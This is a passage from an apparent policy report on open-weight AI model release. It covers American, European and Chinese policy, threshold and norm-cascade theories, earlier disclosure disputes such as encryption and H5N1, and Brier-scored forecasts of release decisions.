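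Others argued for controls. Joe Khawam, a lawyer, wrote in September that export controls could still reduce the risks of open models if the government applied them at the right points, before publication puts the weights beyond its control. Anthropic's report that month on the hacking ability of GLM-5.3 strengthened the case for checks before release. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* named Hillary Clinton among those who considered open models riskier than equally powerful closed ones. The libertarian institute answered that a government favouring one way of building AI over another was the greater danger.

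Any American licence for weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. There is a precedent from the disputes over encryption, in which a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Nobody reads a list of trillions of numbers for the ideas in it, so a court might well treat weights differently.

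In practice, the government took only limited action against Chinese models. As of mid-October, it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Companies also responded. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the history of a conversation with Claude, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

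In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, another Reuters report, published by Hindustan Times, describes this as a way to "name and shame" users without imposing a restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. The requirement would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones through American providers.

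The House committees that urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems published their report on 21 November. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises its figures. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The traffic figure is a poor guide to the whole market because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run open models on their own machines.

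Uren found the report vague about the security risks because it warned of problems that ordinary tests might miss, and any model may have such problems. DoorDash, one of three companies the committees studied, told them it treated these models' output as untrusted and checked the files before using them. Uren took the danger of dependence more seriously and welcomed the recommendation that the United States build up its own open models.

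Huang was the best-known defender of open weights, and his position also weakened that month. Nvidia said he had been the target of a foreign intelligence operation, and lawmakers called for a tougher line on China. By 1 December he was preparing to answer questions under oath from three House committees, according to the Khaleej Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The committees mainly wanted to know where Nvidia's chips had gone.

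### The European exemption

The European Union has changed course much less. Its AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model's weights publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

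The exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each weight in use, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need

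6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵

operations, so it would lose the exemption. The same model would have fallen well below the 10²⁶ operations that Biden's order, SB 1047 and the export rule all used.

The licence can matter as much as the computing power. Moonshot published K3 under its own licence, which requires companies that earn a lot by reselling access to the model to sign a separate agreement. The Commission's guidelines do not count a licence with such conditions as free and open-source. So although K3's weights are open, it would probably not qualify even if it were small enough.

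European governments also feared dependence on foreign AI when they negotiated the EU AI Act. In late 2023, France and Germany resisted strict duties on general-purpose models, partly to keep France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha from falling further behind American companies.

### China's two aims

China's leaders present openness as a principle. In July, Fortune (2026) noted that Xi was making much the same case against restrictions as the one in Huang's letter. In September, the state newspaper Global Times accused Congress of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones (Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*). It contrasted this with what it called China's open, inclusive and "win-win" approach.

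Within China, the government has controlled AI since 2023 mostly through the services people use. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it, undergo a security assessment and keep its answers within political limits. The rules do not cover research or models offered only abroad. DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore publish weights for the world while the government controlled what Chinese users could see, so for several years open release hardly conflicted with political control.

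Export controls and open release conflict once the weights themselves are dangerous. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks. Publishing weights makes them available abroad, so such a ban would limit open release even if it never mentioned open weights. Tencent and Moonshot evidently read it that way, since they reduced their models' hacking ability before publishing them. In December, DeepSeek published safety conditions for releasing its strongest models, which fits the same move toward limiting open release.

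Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this comes from concern about misuse. Chinese open models won users abroad while their developers were behind and had little to lose by giving them away. Now that those models are close to the frontier, China has the same reason as the United States to keep the best ones from its rival. Alibaba's decision to charge for Qwen4-Max suggests a commercial reason as well.

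### One fear, two policies

American politicians have used the fear of China to argue for nearly every policy on open weights. They can do this because the fear of China covers several different fears.

| What people fear | What they propose | Effect on openness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies and the army will use American models | Keep American weights secret | Less |
| Other countries will build on Chinese models | Publish good American ones | More |
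| American companies will come to depend on Chinese models | Discourage or ban Chinese models, or publish American substitutes | Either |
| Chinese developers will copy closed American models | Act against distillation | Little directly |

The ATOM Project argues from the second and third fears. It counts at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models equal or surpass the best American one, and concludes that America must regain the lead in open models to win users and secure its own technology. The last fear weighs somewhat against openness. According to the Manhattan Institute, American laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they worry about distillation.

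Which fear prevails seems to depend on who is ahead. Publishing an American model eight months ahead of anything in China would give Chinese developers up to eight months of progress. Publishing one that only matched K3 would give them almost nothing, because they already have K3, but it might win back customers in Brazil or Indonesia. So an official can, without contradiction, want the best American model kept closed and a slightly weaker one published. The record since 2024 fits this fairly well. Concern about the Chinese army's use of Llama gave way to the Action Plan's promotion of open models after R1, and bills and proposals for more open models followed K3.

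If this is right, American support for open weights is less secure than it looks from the number of signatures, because it depends partly on the best open models being Chinese. If an American developer published a model that was clearly better than anything in China, officials who now ask for such a model would have a reason to regret asking.

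## How norms of disclosure spread, settle or fail

Officials who support open weights because China leads in them could change their minds if America took the lead. A release norm would be harder to change. It is a shared expectation about how developers should release models of a given capability, and developers follow it partly because they expect others to. It is unclear whether AI has such a norm yet, but social scientists have worked out how norms can spread through a group, and scientists and engineers have had several earlier disputes about disclosure.

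### One hundred thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines decisions in which each person watches what others do, using a riot as its main example. A person's threshold is the number or share of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of zero will start alone, and someone with a threshold of 80% waits until most of the crowd has joined.

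Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of rioters they must see before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 are in it. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by "solid citizens" in the second.

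The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, too small a difference for a survey to detect. Nearly identical distributions of opinion can therefore produce opposite norms. If all AI developers publish their weights, or all withhold them, an observer can't conclude that most of them wanted that outcome.

The same reasoning works for any set of thresholds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share acting at time *t*. Then

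*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried this on a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, only a few people rioted. As he spread them out, the number rose slowly to about six, until the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2. Just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100. The average had not moved at all.

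People also pay more attention to some neighbours than to others. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100. This person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Friendships can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's team added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter. An AI company that watches two close rivals and ignores everyone else could have a similar effect.

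Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned whether cascades are really so fragile. Granovetter's rioters always act exactly when they reach their threshold, but real people sometimes act early or hesitate. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of acting,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already acting, and a larger *m* means that people keep more strictly to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2 and one rioter in the square, each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of acting in the next round. Adding up everyone's chances gives about four expected rioters, so the missing threshold hardly matters. In their simulations most of the unpredictability disappeared, and a group with nobody willing to go first could start by accident.

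They found that these effects become much stronger in larger groups. Perhaps a dozen developers make the most capable open-weight models, so each one's exact threshold probably matters more than it would in a crowd of thousands. The threshold model assumes that people are more willing to act when others have acted, but a company might gain less from publishing an AI model once its rivals have published similar ones.

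### Views that people keep to themselves

Granovetter took people's preferences as given. The economist Timur Kuran added that social pressure often leads people to misstate their preferences in public, which he called preference falsification. Kuran (1989) explained that a government people hate in private can look unshakeable because nobody wants to be the first to oppose it openly. A minor shock may then bring it down.

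Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, argued that before communism fell in Eastern Europe in 1989, people misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising by hiding their dislike of their governments. The Czechoslovak government surveyed public opinion, but its bulletin warned researchers that the results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Hidden opposition could therefore grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. Kuran predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world, because observers cannot see the opinions they would need to predict them.

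Something similar could happen inside AI companies. A researcher at a company known for open models might think the next one is too dangerous to publish but keep quiet because colleagues treat openness as loyalty. Someone at a closed company who wants the weights published has the same reason to keep quiet. If there are many such people, a few resignations or an open letter could quickly change what staff say. Surveys of the same staff before and after would then seem to show people changing their minds, when they had only started saying what they already thought.

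Researchers can look for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They show half of a company's staff three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three and a fourth, such as "My company should not publish the weights of its next model." If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 1.9, about 40% of staff agree with the added statement, though no individual has admitted to it. If only 10% say the same under their own names, the other 30% are probably hiding their view. The method needs many respondents, because even with 200 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

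### The life of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the life of an international norm. In the first, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned in this way for the rule that armies must spare the wounded and those who treat them. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Other governments then adopt the norm largely because they want to belong and be well thought of. The final stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm without discussing it.

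Women's suffrage shows the difference between the first two stages. Only twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from a suffrage movement at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without any such pressure. The ban on land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it in May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of the year.

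In both cases the cascade began when about a third of the world's states had accepted the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely begins earlier. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because both norms succeeded. A norm that stalled after a third of states had accepted it would be a counterexample, but it would also be less well known. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of when a tipping point will occur and that many norms never reach one. The temperance movement, which many suffrage campaigners also supported, never did.

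They add that some states are "critical", meaning that their refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. For land mines, these were the countries that made or used the weapons, and support from France and Britain probably helped. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

One developer's refusal to comply would undermine a norm against publishing dangerous weights much more than a norm in favour of publishing. If eleven of twelve developers withhold a certain kind of model and the twelfth publishes an equally capable one, anyone in the world can download it, so the norm works only if every developer able to build such a model follows it. When a company refuses to publish, people can still use the models that others have released.

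Finnemore and Sikkink also review claims about which norms spread most easily. Clear and specific norms seem to spread more easily, as do those that protect innocent people from bodily harm when few steps separate the act from the harm. The ban on publishing sexual images of real people without their consent is fairly clear, and the victims are obvious. A norm against publishing the weights of a model that is too capable is vague, and many steps separate the download from any victim.

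### Signs of a norm in AI release

OpenAI tried to start a norm in 2019 with the staged release of GPT-2, which it called "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how others reacted. A University of Washington team had built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that people could study it. The team at first sent the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, then published it several months later. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he argued that the models did carry dangers and that this was a reason for openness. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, staged release had a norm entrepreneur and a few partial followers,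 but it did not cascade.

The best candidate for a cascade came at the end of 2026. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their models before publishing them, Alibaba withheld its best model, and DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its strongest ones. These four might be a third of the developers that matter. But they restricted their models in three different ways, so it is hard to say what norm they were adopting. They also acted after China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed its export ban, so they may have been responding to the government rather than copying one another.

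The open letter of July 2026 has the same weakness as evidence, although its list of signatories grew more than tenfold in ten days. Some companies may have signed because others had, but some may have agreed from the start and needed a week for their lawyers to approve it.

A researcher could test for a threshold effect by asking developers in advance how many of their rivals would have to withhold a model before they would too. If the developers later acted in the order their answers implied, and no new law or incident explained the timing, that would be fairly strong evidence of the effect. No such survey of AI developers appears to exist. A simpler sign, suggested by the history of women's suffrage, would be a developer restricting a model without pressure from its government or customers.

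The excuses people make are also evidence of which norms they recognise. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that American officials felt they had to explain why they still used land mines in Korea, which showed that they recognised a norm against the weapons. AI developers now justify both withholding models and releasing them. Alibaba softened the news about Qwen4-Max by promising smaller models soon, which suggests that it saw an expectation of openness. OpenAI published misuse tests with gpt-oss, and Z.ai let security partners examine GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which suggests that both saw an expectation of caution. The two norms seem to be competing, and neither is so well established that developers follow it without explaining themselves.

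There is less evidence of preference falsification. The clearest case is Ilya Sutskever's email of January 2016, which was franker about how long OpenAI's openness would last than the company's public statements were. But this was a company managing its reputation rather than a person hiding an opinion for fear of colleagues. The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers is weaker evidence. Prominent researchers had publicly attacked OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, yet few of those surveyed saw sharing a trained model as an absolute duty. The majority who did not speak out may have been less attached to openness than the critics, or may just have had no strong feelings. To find out which, someone would have to ask the same people the same question both anonymously and by name.

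### Four earlier disputes

Other fields have argued for longer about what experts should disclose, so it is possible to see how some of those arguments ended.

| Dispute | Starting norm | Trigger | Time taken | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists choose their own experiments and publish them | New methods of joining DNA, 1973 | About two years from the 1974 call for a pause to federal rules | Experiments resume under safety rules | Yes, in a looser form |
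| Export of encryption | The US government restricts it as a weapon | The program PGP spreads abroad, 1991 | About eight and a half years | Most restrictions end in 2000 | Largely |
| Software vulnerabilities | Finders tell the software's maker privately | Makers are slow to fix flaws, and a public mailing list opens in 1993 | About seven years to the first widely known deadline | The maker hears first, and the public after a deadline | Yes, with disputes about the length |
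| H5N1 flu papers | Scientists publish their methods in full | Two teams make bird flu spread between ferrets, 2011 | About three months for the papers, a year for the pause | Both papers appear in full | Yes for the papers, but rules on the experiments kept changing |

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health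 (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding.

The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, as the experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared, though the review committees still exist. Asilomar worked partly because the field was small and most American laboratories depended on NIH funding. But the dispute was about which experiments to do, and scientists kept publishing their results.

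**Encryption.** The American government at first restricted the spread of strong encryption, treating it as a munition that companies needed a licence to export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

By then companies wanted encryption for online shopping and banking, and American software makers complained that they could sell foreigners only a weak version. In 1997 a graduate student took three and a half hours to break a message encrypted at the level the government freely allowed for export. The government relented in January 2000, letting companies export most encryption products after a review and letting programmers publish source code online if they notified officials. Governments still ask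 for access to encrypted messages, but the old export rules have not returned.

People who found a security flaw in software in the 1980s usually told its maker, who might take months to fix it or ignore the report. In 1993 frustrated researchers started publishing flaws in full on a mailing list called Bugtraq. This embarrassed companies into acting, but also gave attackers instructions. A compromise emerged over the following years, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fixed period. CERT, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, set the period at 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero chose 90 days in 2014.

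This happened without a law. Researchers find flaws all the time, so researchers and companies had many chances to learn how the other would behave, and a company that ignored a deadline soon faced consequences. AI developers release models far less often, and each release is different.

**H5N1.** In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. That December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments in January 2012 and later extended it to a year.

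The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, voting 12 to 6 in Fouchier's case. One practical difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by June. Governments then turned to the experiments themselves. The United States paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause until officials had written a new policy.

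### Which comparisons fit model weights

Both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 argued mostly by analogy to software vulnerabilities. OpenAI took its vocabulary from computer security, and Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two master's students at Brown University who replicated the model, argued that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at Oxford, thought the analogy misleading. They proposed comparing fields by whether a given disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. They considered only deliberate misuse and set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

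Publishing knowledge gives attackers little help if they would have found it anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. The harm also depends on whether defenders can find a remedy and get it to everyone at risk.

Software flaws do well on this test because attackers can often find them independently, the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Mechanical locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Knowledge of uranium enrichment does worse still, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone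 protect people from a nuclear explosion.

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more than the software. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits social habits. These are on average harder to fix than software, though many cases have some remedy. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and the obvious defence would be to stop trusting voices. Programs that detect AI-made material offer only limited help. When Grover's creators filtered its articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

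Their idea of a Goldilocks zone applies well to weights, which they thought were most useful to people who could not afford to train a model. The zone was narrow for GPT-2, because two students could replicate it. It is far wider for Kimi K3, because many companies, governments and criminal groups could rent the machines to run it but very few could train it. So the argument that attackers would get the same ability anyway is weaker than it was in 2019, unless somebody else publishes an equivalent model.

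But their argument about social habits fits GLM-5.3 poorly, because a model that attacks software exploits flaws that programmers can fix. Software vulnerabilities are therefore a better comparison for it than they were for GPT-2. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed the same sequence as vulnerability disclosure, with defenders hearing first. The comparison fails on scale, however, because a 90-day deadline gives a company time to repair one flaw, whereas a published model can go on finding new ones for as long as people run it.

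Encryption is the comparison that most favours open weights. In both cases one country tried to control something that anyone can copy, and foreign alternatives undermined the controls. But encryption mainly protects its users and hinders police and spies who want to read their messages, while a capable model can be used to attack as well as defend. AI is also easier to control at the development stage. Zimmermann could write PGP on his own, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, whose export governments can restrict.

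For models that could help someone make a biological weapon, the flu papers are a closer comparison. A vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software patch, and an author cannot withdraw a published method. But a scientific paper is of little use to readers without laboratory skills, while a model can answer their questions and fill some of the gaps in their knowledge. AI developers can also sell access through an API, an option the flu researchers lacked. This makes compromise easier than it was in 2012 and weakens the argument that a developer must either publish everything or deprive everyone of the benefits.

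Asilomar shows that experts can agree to wait before anyone has been harmed, but its conditions are the hardest to reproduce. The biologists were not selling competing products. Their precautions worked by keeping bacteria inside a laboratory, which has no equivalent for model weights that anyone can download. The nearest equivalent to Asilomar in AI would be an agreement on safety tests before release, and no single funder could impose it on companies in both the United States and China.

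Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. In Granovetter's terms, they are asking each developer to have a threshold of zero, which means holding back even if nobody else does. A developer who gives the excuse has a high threshold, because it will hold back only if nearly everyone else does. If all twelve leading developers reason that way, all twelve will publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. A developer who follows the advice alone is at a disadvantage, since a rival may release an equivalent model four months later. The advice could still be worth following if one or two others have low thresholds and are waiting for someone else to hold back first.

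## Forecasting release policy: the record and a worked method

A developer that would withhold a model only if its rivals did too has to predict what those rivals and its government will do. Forecasting websites have collected probabilities on such questions since at least 2023, but only seven questions about the release of weights appear to have both a published probability and a clear outcome, which outsiders need to score a forecast. The seven questions cover four events, and none concerns a Chinese developer or a government restriction.

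### Seven questions about four events

All seven come from Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines the probabilities its members submit. Manifold's users bet play money, and the price of a bet that pays 100 if an event happens serves as the event's probability in percent.

The Brier rule scores a forecast by squaring the gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

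score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model tested. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, did slightly better.

On two of the seven questions, the forecast looks excellent only because it was recorded at the end of the question's life, when the answer was nearly known. The Metaculus crowd finished at 1% on *Will OpenAI open-source GPT-3 before 2024?* and at 99% on *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*. Metaculus also scores the crowd over a question's whole life, and a constant 50% forecast scores zero. The crowd scored 80.4 points on the GPT-3 question but only 22.0 on the GPT-4 question, so it was probably much less sure of the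 second answer early on. The way Metaculus treats questions that resolve early may explain some of the difference.

Four more questions concern OpenAI's return to open weights. Sam Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that an open-weight model would follow within months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*. In April, traders on Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* gave a 79% chance of a release before August and 87% before September. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August, so the first forecast did badly and the second did very well, although both came from much the same expectation. The prices were also inconsistent, because traders gave only an 84% chance of a release before November, which cannot be less likely than a release before September.

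Two related questions, listed in July under Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI’s open-weight model?*, had the same fault. By 2 August, days before the release, their probabilities had risen from 88% to 97% and from 84% to 90%. Manifold's *OpenAI releases open-source model exceeding 8B parameters by EOY2026?* was also at 97% that day.

All these prices date from after Altman's announcement, so they mostly measured how likely OpenAI was to keep to its plan. A 2024 forecast that the company would change its policy would have been far more impressive, but there appears to be no dated forecast that gave a probability.

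The remaining question was whether Meta would at some point deploy its best language model without releasing the weights. In July 2025 a list on Manifold's *When will Meta release Llama 5?* showed a 75% chance of this, and Meta did it with Muse Spark in April 2026. But Axios reported just before the launch that Meta planned to offer open versions later, so a question about whether Meta would give up open weights would have had a different answer.

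| Question | Platform | Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI open-sources GPT-3 before 2024 | Metaculus | 1% | At closing | No | 0.0001 |
| Open model at GPT-4's level before 2027 | Metaculus | 99% | At closing | Yes | 0.0001 |
| OpenAI publishes weights before August 2025 | Manifold | 79% | April 2025 | No | 0.624 |
| OpenAI publishes weights before September 2025 | Manifold | 87% | April 2025 | Yes | 0.017 |
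| New open-weight OpenAI model before September 2025 | Manifold | 88% | July 2025 | Yes | 0.014 |
| OpenAI releases weights by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 84% | July 2025 | Yes | 0.026 |
| Open OpenAI model above 8 billion parameters by the end of 2026 | Manifold | 97% | August 2025 | Yes | 0.001 |
| Meta deploys its best model without the weights | Manifold | 75% | July 2025 | Yes | 0.063 |

The outcomes in the Manifold rows are based on what the companies did, and Manifold's own rulings could differ. The eight scores, two of them from the same question, average 0.093, slightly better than GPT-4.5's score on a much wider range of questions. But the August deadline row contributes more than four fifths of the total, and without it the average drops to 0.017. With so few scores, the average is almost no evidence of how well anyone can forecast release policy.

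### Forecasts about governments

Questions about government restrictions are harder to score, because most are still open or turn on a disputed word.

On 15 July, the price on the betting market Polymarket implied a 17% chance that the US government would ban an open-source model during 2026, according to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026), which displays Polymarket's data. People had traded only about $262, so one modest bet could have moved the price. A similar question about a major Chinese model stood at 22% that month, after $25 of trading (Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*). Neither event had happened by early December. If neither happens by the end of the year, the two forecasts will score 0.029 and 0.048.

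Traders put more money on a broader question, Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026). On 4 July they put the chance at 44%, and they had traded about $5,500 in a day. Three weeks earlier, a government order had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The question covers closed models too, so its price is weak evidence about open weights.

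The most instructive case is a question about export controls whose answer depends on what "enact" means. In about January 2025, the 74 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* put the chance at 75% that this would happen before 2026. The Biden administration published an export rule on closed models that same month, but the next administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. The answer is therefore yes if "enact" means publishing a rule, but probably no if it means enforcing one. The formal repeal was still incomplete that autumn, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025).

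The research organisation RAND runs its own forecasting crowd. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd's estimated probability that Washington would impose new export controls on chips, cloud computing or model weights during 2025 fell from 56% on 31 July to 10% in early December. Only 26 days then remained for a new rule, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters had learned anything about policy.

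Traders also became less convinced that at least three prominent American politicians would call for a ban on open weights by March 2026. Manifold's *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight* showed a probability of 37% in October 2025. By late November it was 30%, as listed on Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025).

Longer-term forecasts remain open. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* was a 25% chance that a new US law would treat powerful open models more strictly than closed ones. Only ten people had answered, and the mean of their answers was 31.5%. In *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), 49 forecasters put the chance of such a release at 60%.

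### Predictions without probabilities

The investor Nathan Benaich and his team end each annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions, then grade them a year later. According to State of AI Report (2026), they have graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Because the predictions have no probabilities, they can't be scored with the Brier rule, and a failed long shot counts the same as a failed safe prediction.

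Four of the 69 predictions bear on release, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts three as correct and one as wrong. The wrong one, made in 2022, was that an elected politician in Britain, the EU or the United States would back regulating AI companies in the way high-security biology laboratories are regulated. One of the correct ones, made in 2024, was that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, which DeepSeek-R1 did.

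The other two hits are less convincing. In 2018 the team predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. The team counted GPT-2 as part of the evidence that this had happened. OpenAI did withhold GPT-2, but for fear of fake news and spam, not because of geopolitical concerns.

In October 2025, State of AI Report's *2025 report launch* predicted that a major AI laboratory would return to open-sourcing frontier models to please the Trump administration. Before grading the prediction, the team set a strict test in *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*. A major frontier laboratory had to publish, or commit to publishing, a model at or near the frontier, and explicitly justify this on grounds of American competitiveness or national strategy. A year later, the team graded the prediction a hit, citing releases by Poolside and Nvidia and a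 commitment by Reflection. But Poolside and Reflection are hardly major frontier laboratories, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker.

Meta would have been a better example. When it published Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that American open-source models should be the best in the world and asked that obstacles to them be removed (quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). He also promised to release the weights of Meta's most advanced model. The hit is therefore defensible, but mostly on evidence that the verdict doesn't cite.

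The team can also grade itself harshly. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, an outside review of the previous year's grades, judged that the team could have claimed seven or eight hits out of ten instead of five. In an analysis of predictions made up to 2024, the team was most accurate about what companies would do (75%) and least accurate about geopolitics and investment (38% each), though the geopolitics figure comes from only four predictions. The team attributes its misses mostly to timing. None of the nine predictions for 2027 is about release policy. The closest is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading closed model.

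Large expert panels are even less help in forecasting release policy. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts about AI's progress and effects, but it does not appear to have asked them whether developers will publish weights. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so one expert's forecast can be a poor guide to what the others think.

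An earlier tournament by the same institute, held in 2022, included 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). This gives no reason to prefer an AI specialist's forecast of release policy to a good generalist's, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with only 38 questions. Another survey, reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, covered benchmarks of AI research ability and real-world effects about equally.

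### Why these forecasts go wrong

Much of the difficulty comes from how the question is worded. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covers several successive years. Metaculus resolved 2024 as no and 2025 as yes, then annulled 2026, which throws out every forecast for that year. Under a strict definition of open source, hardly any well-known model would count. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition.

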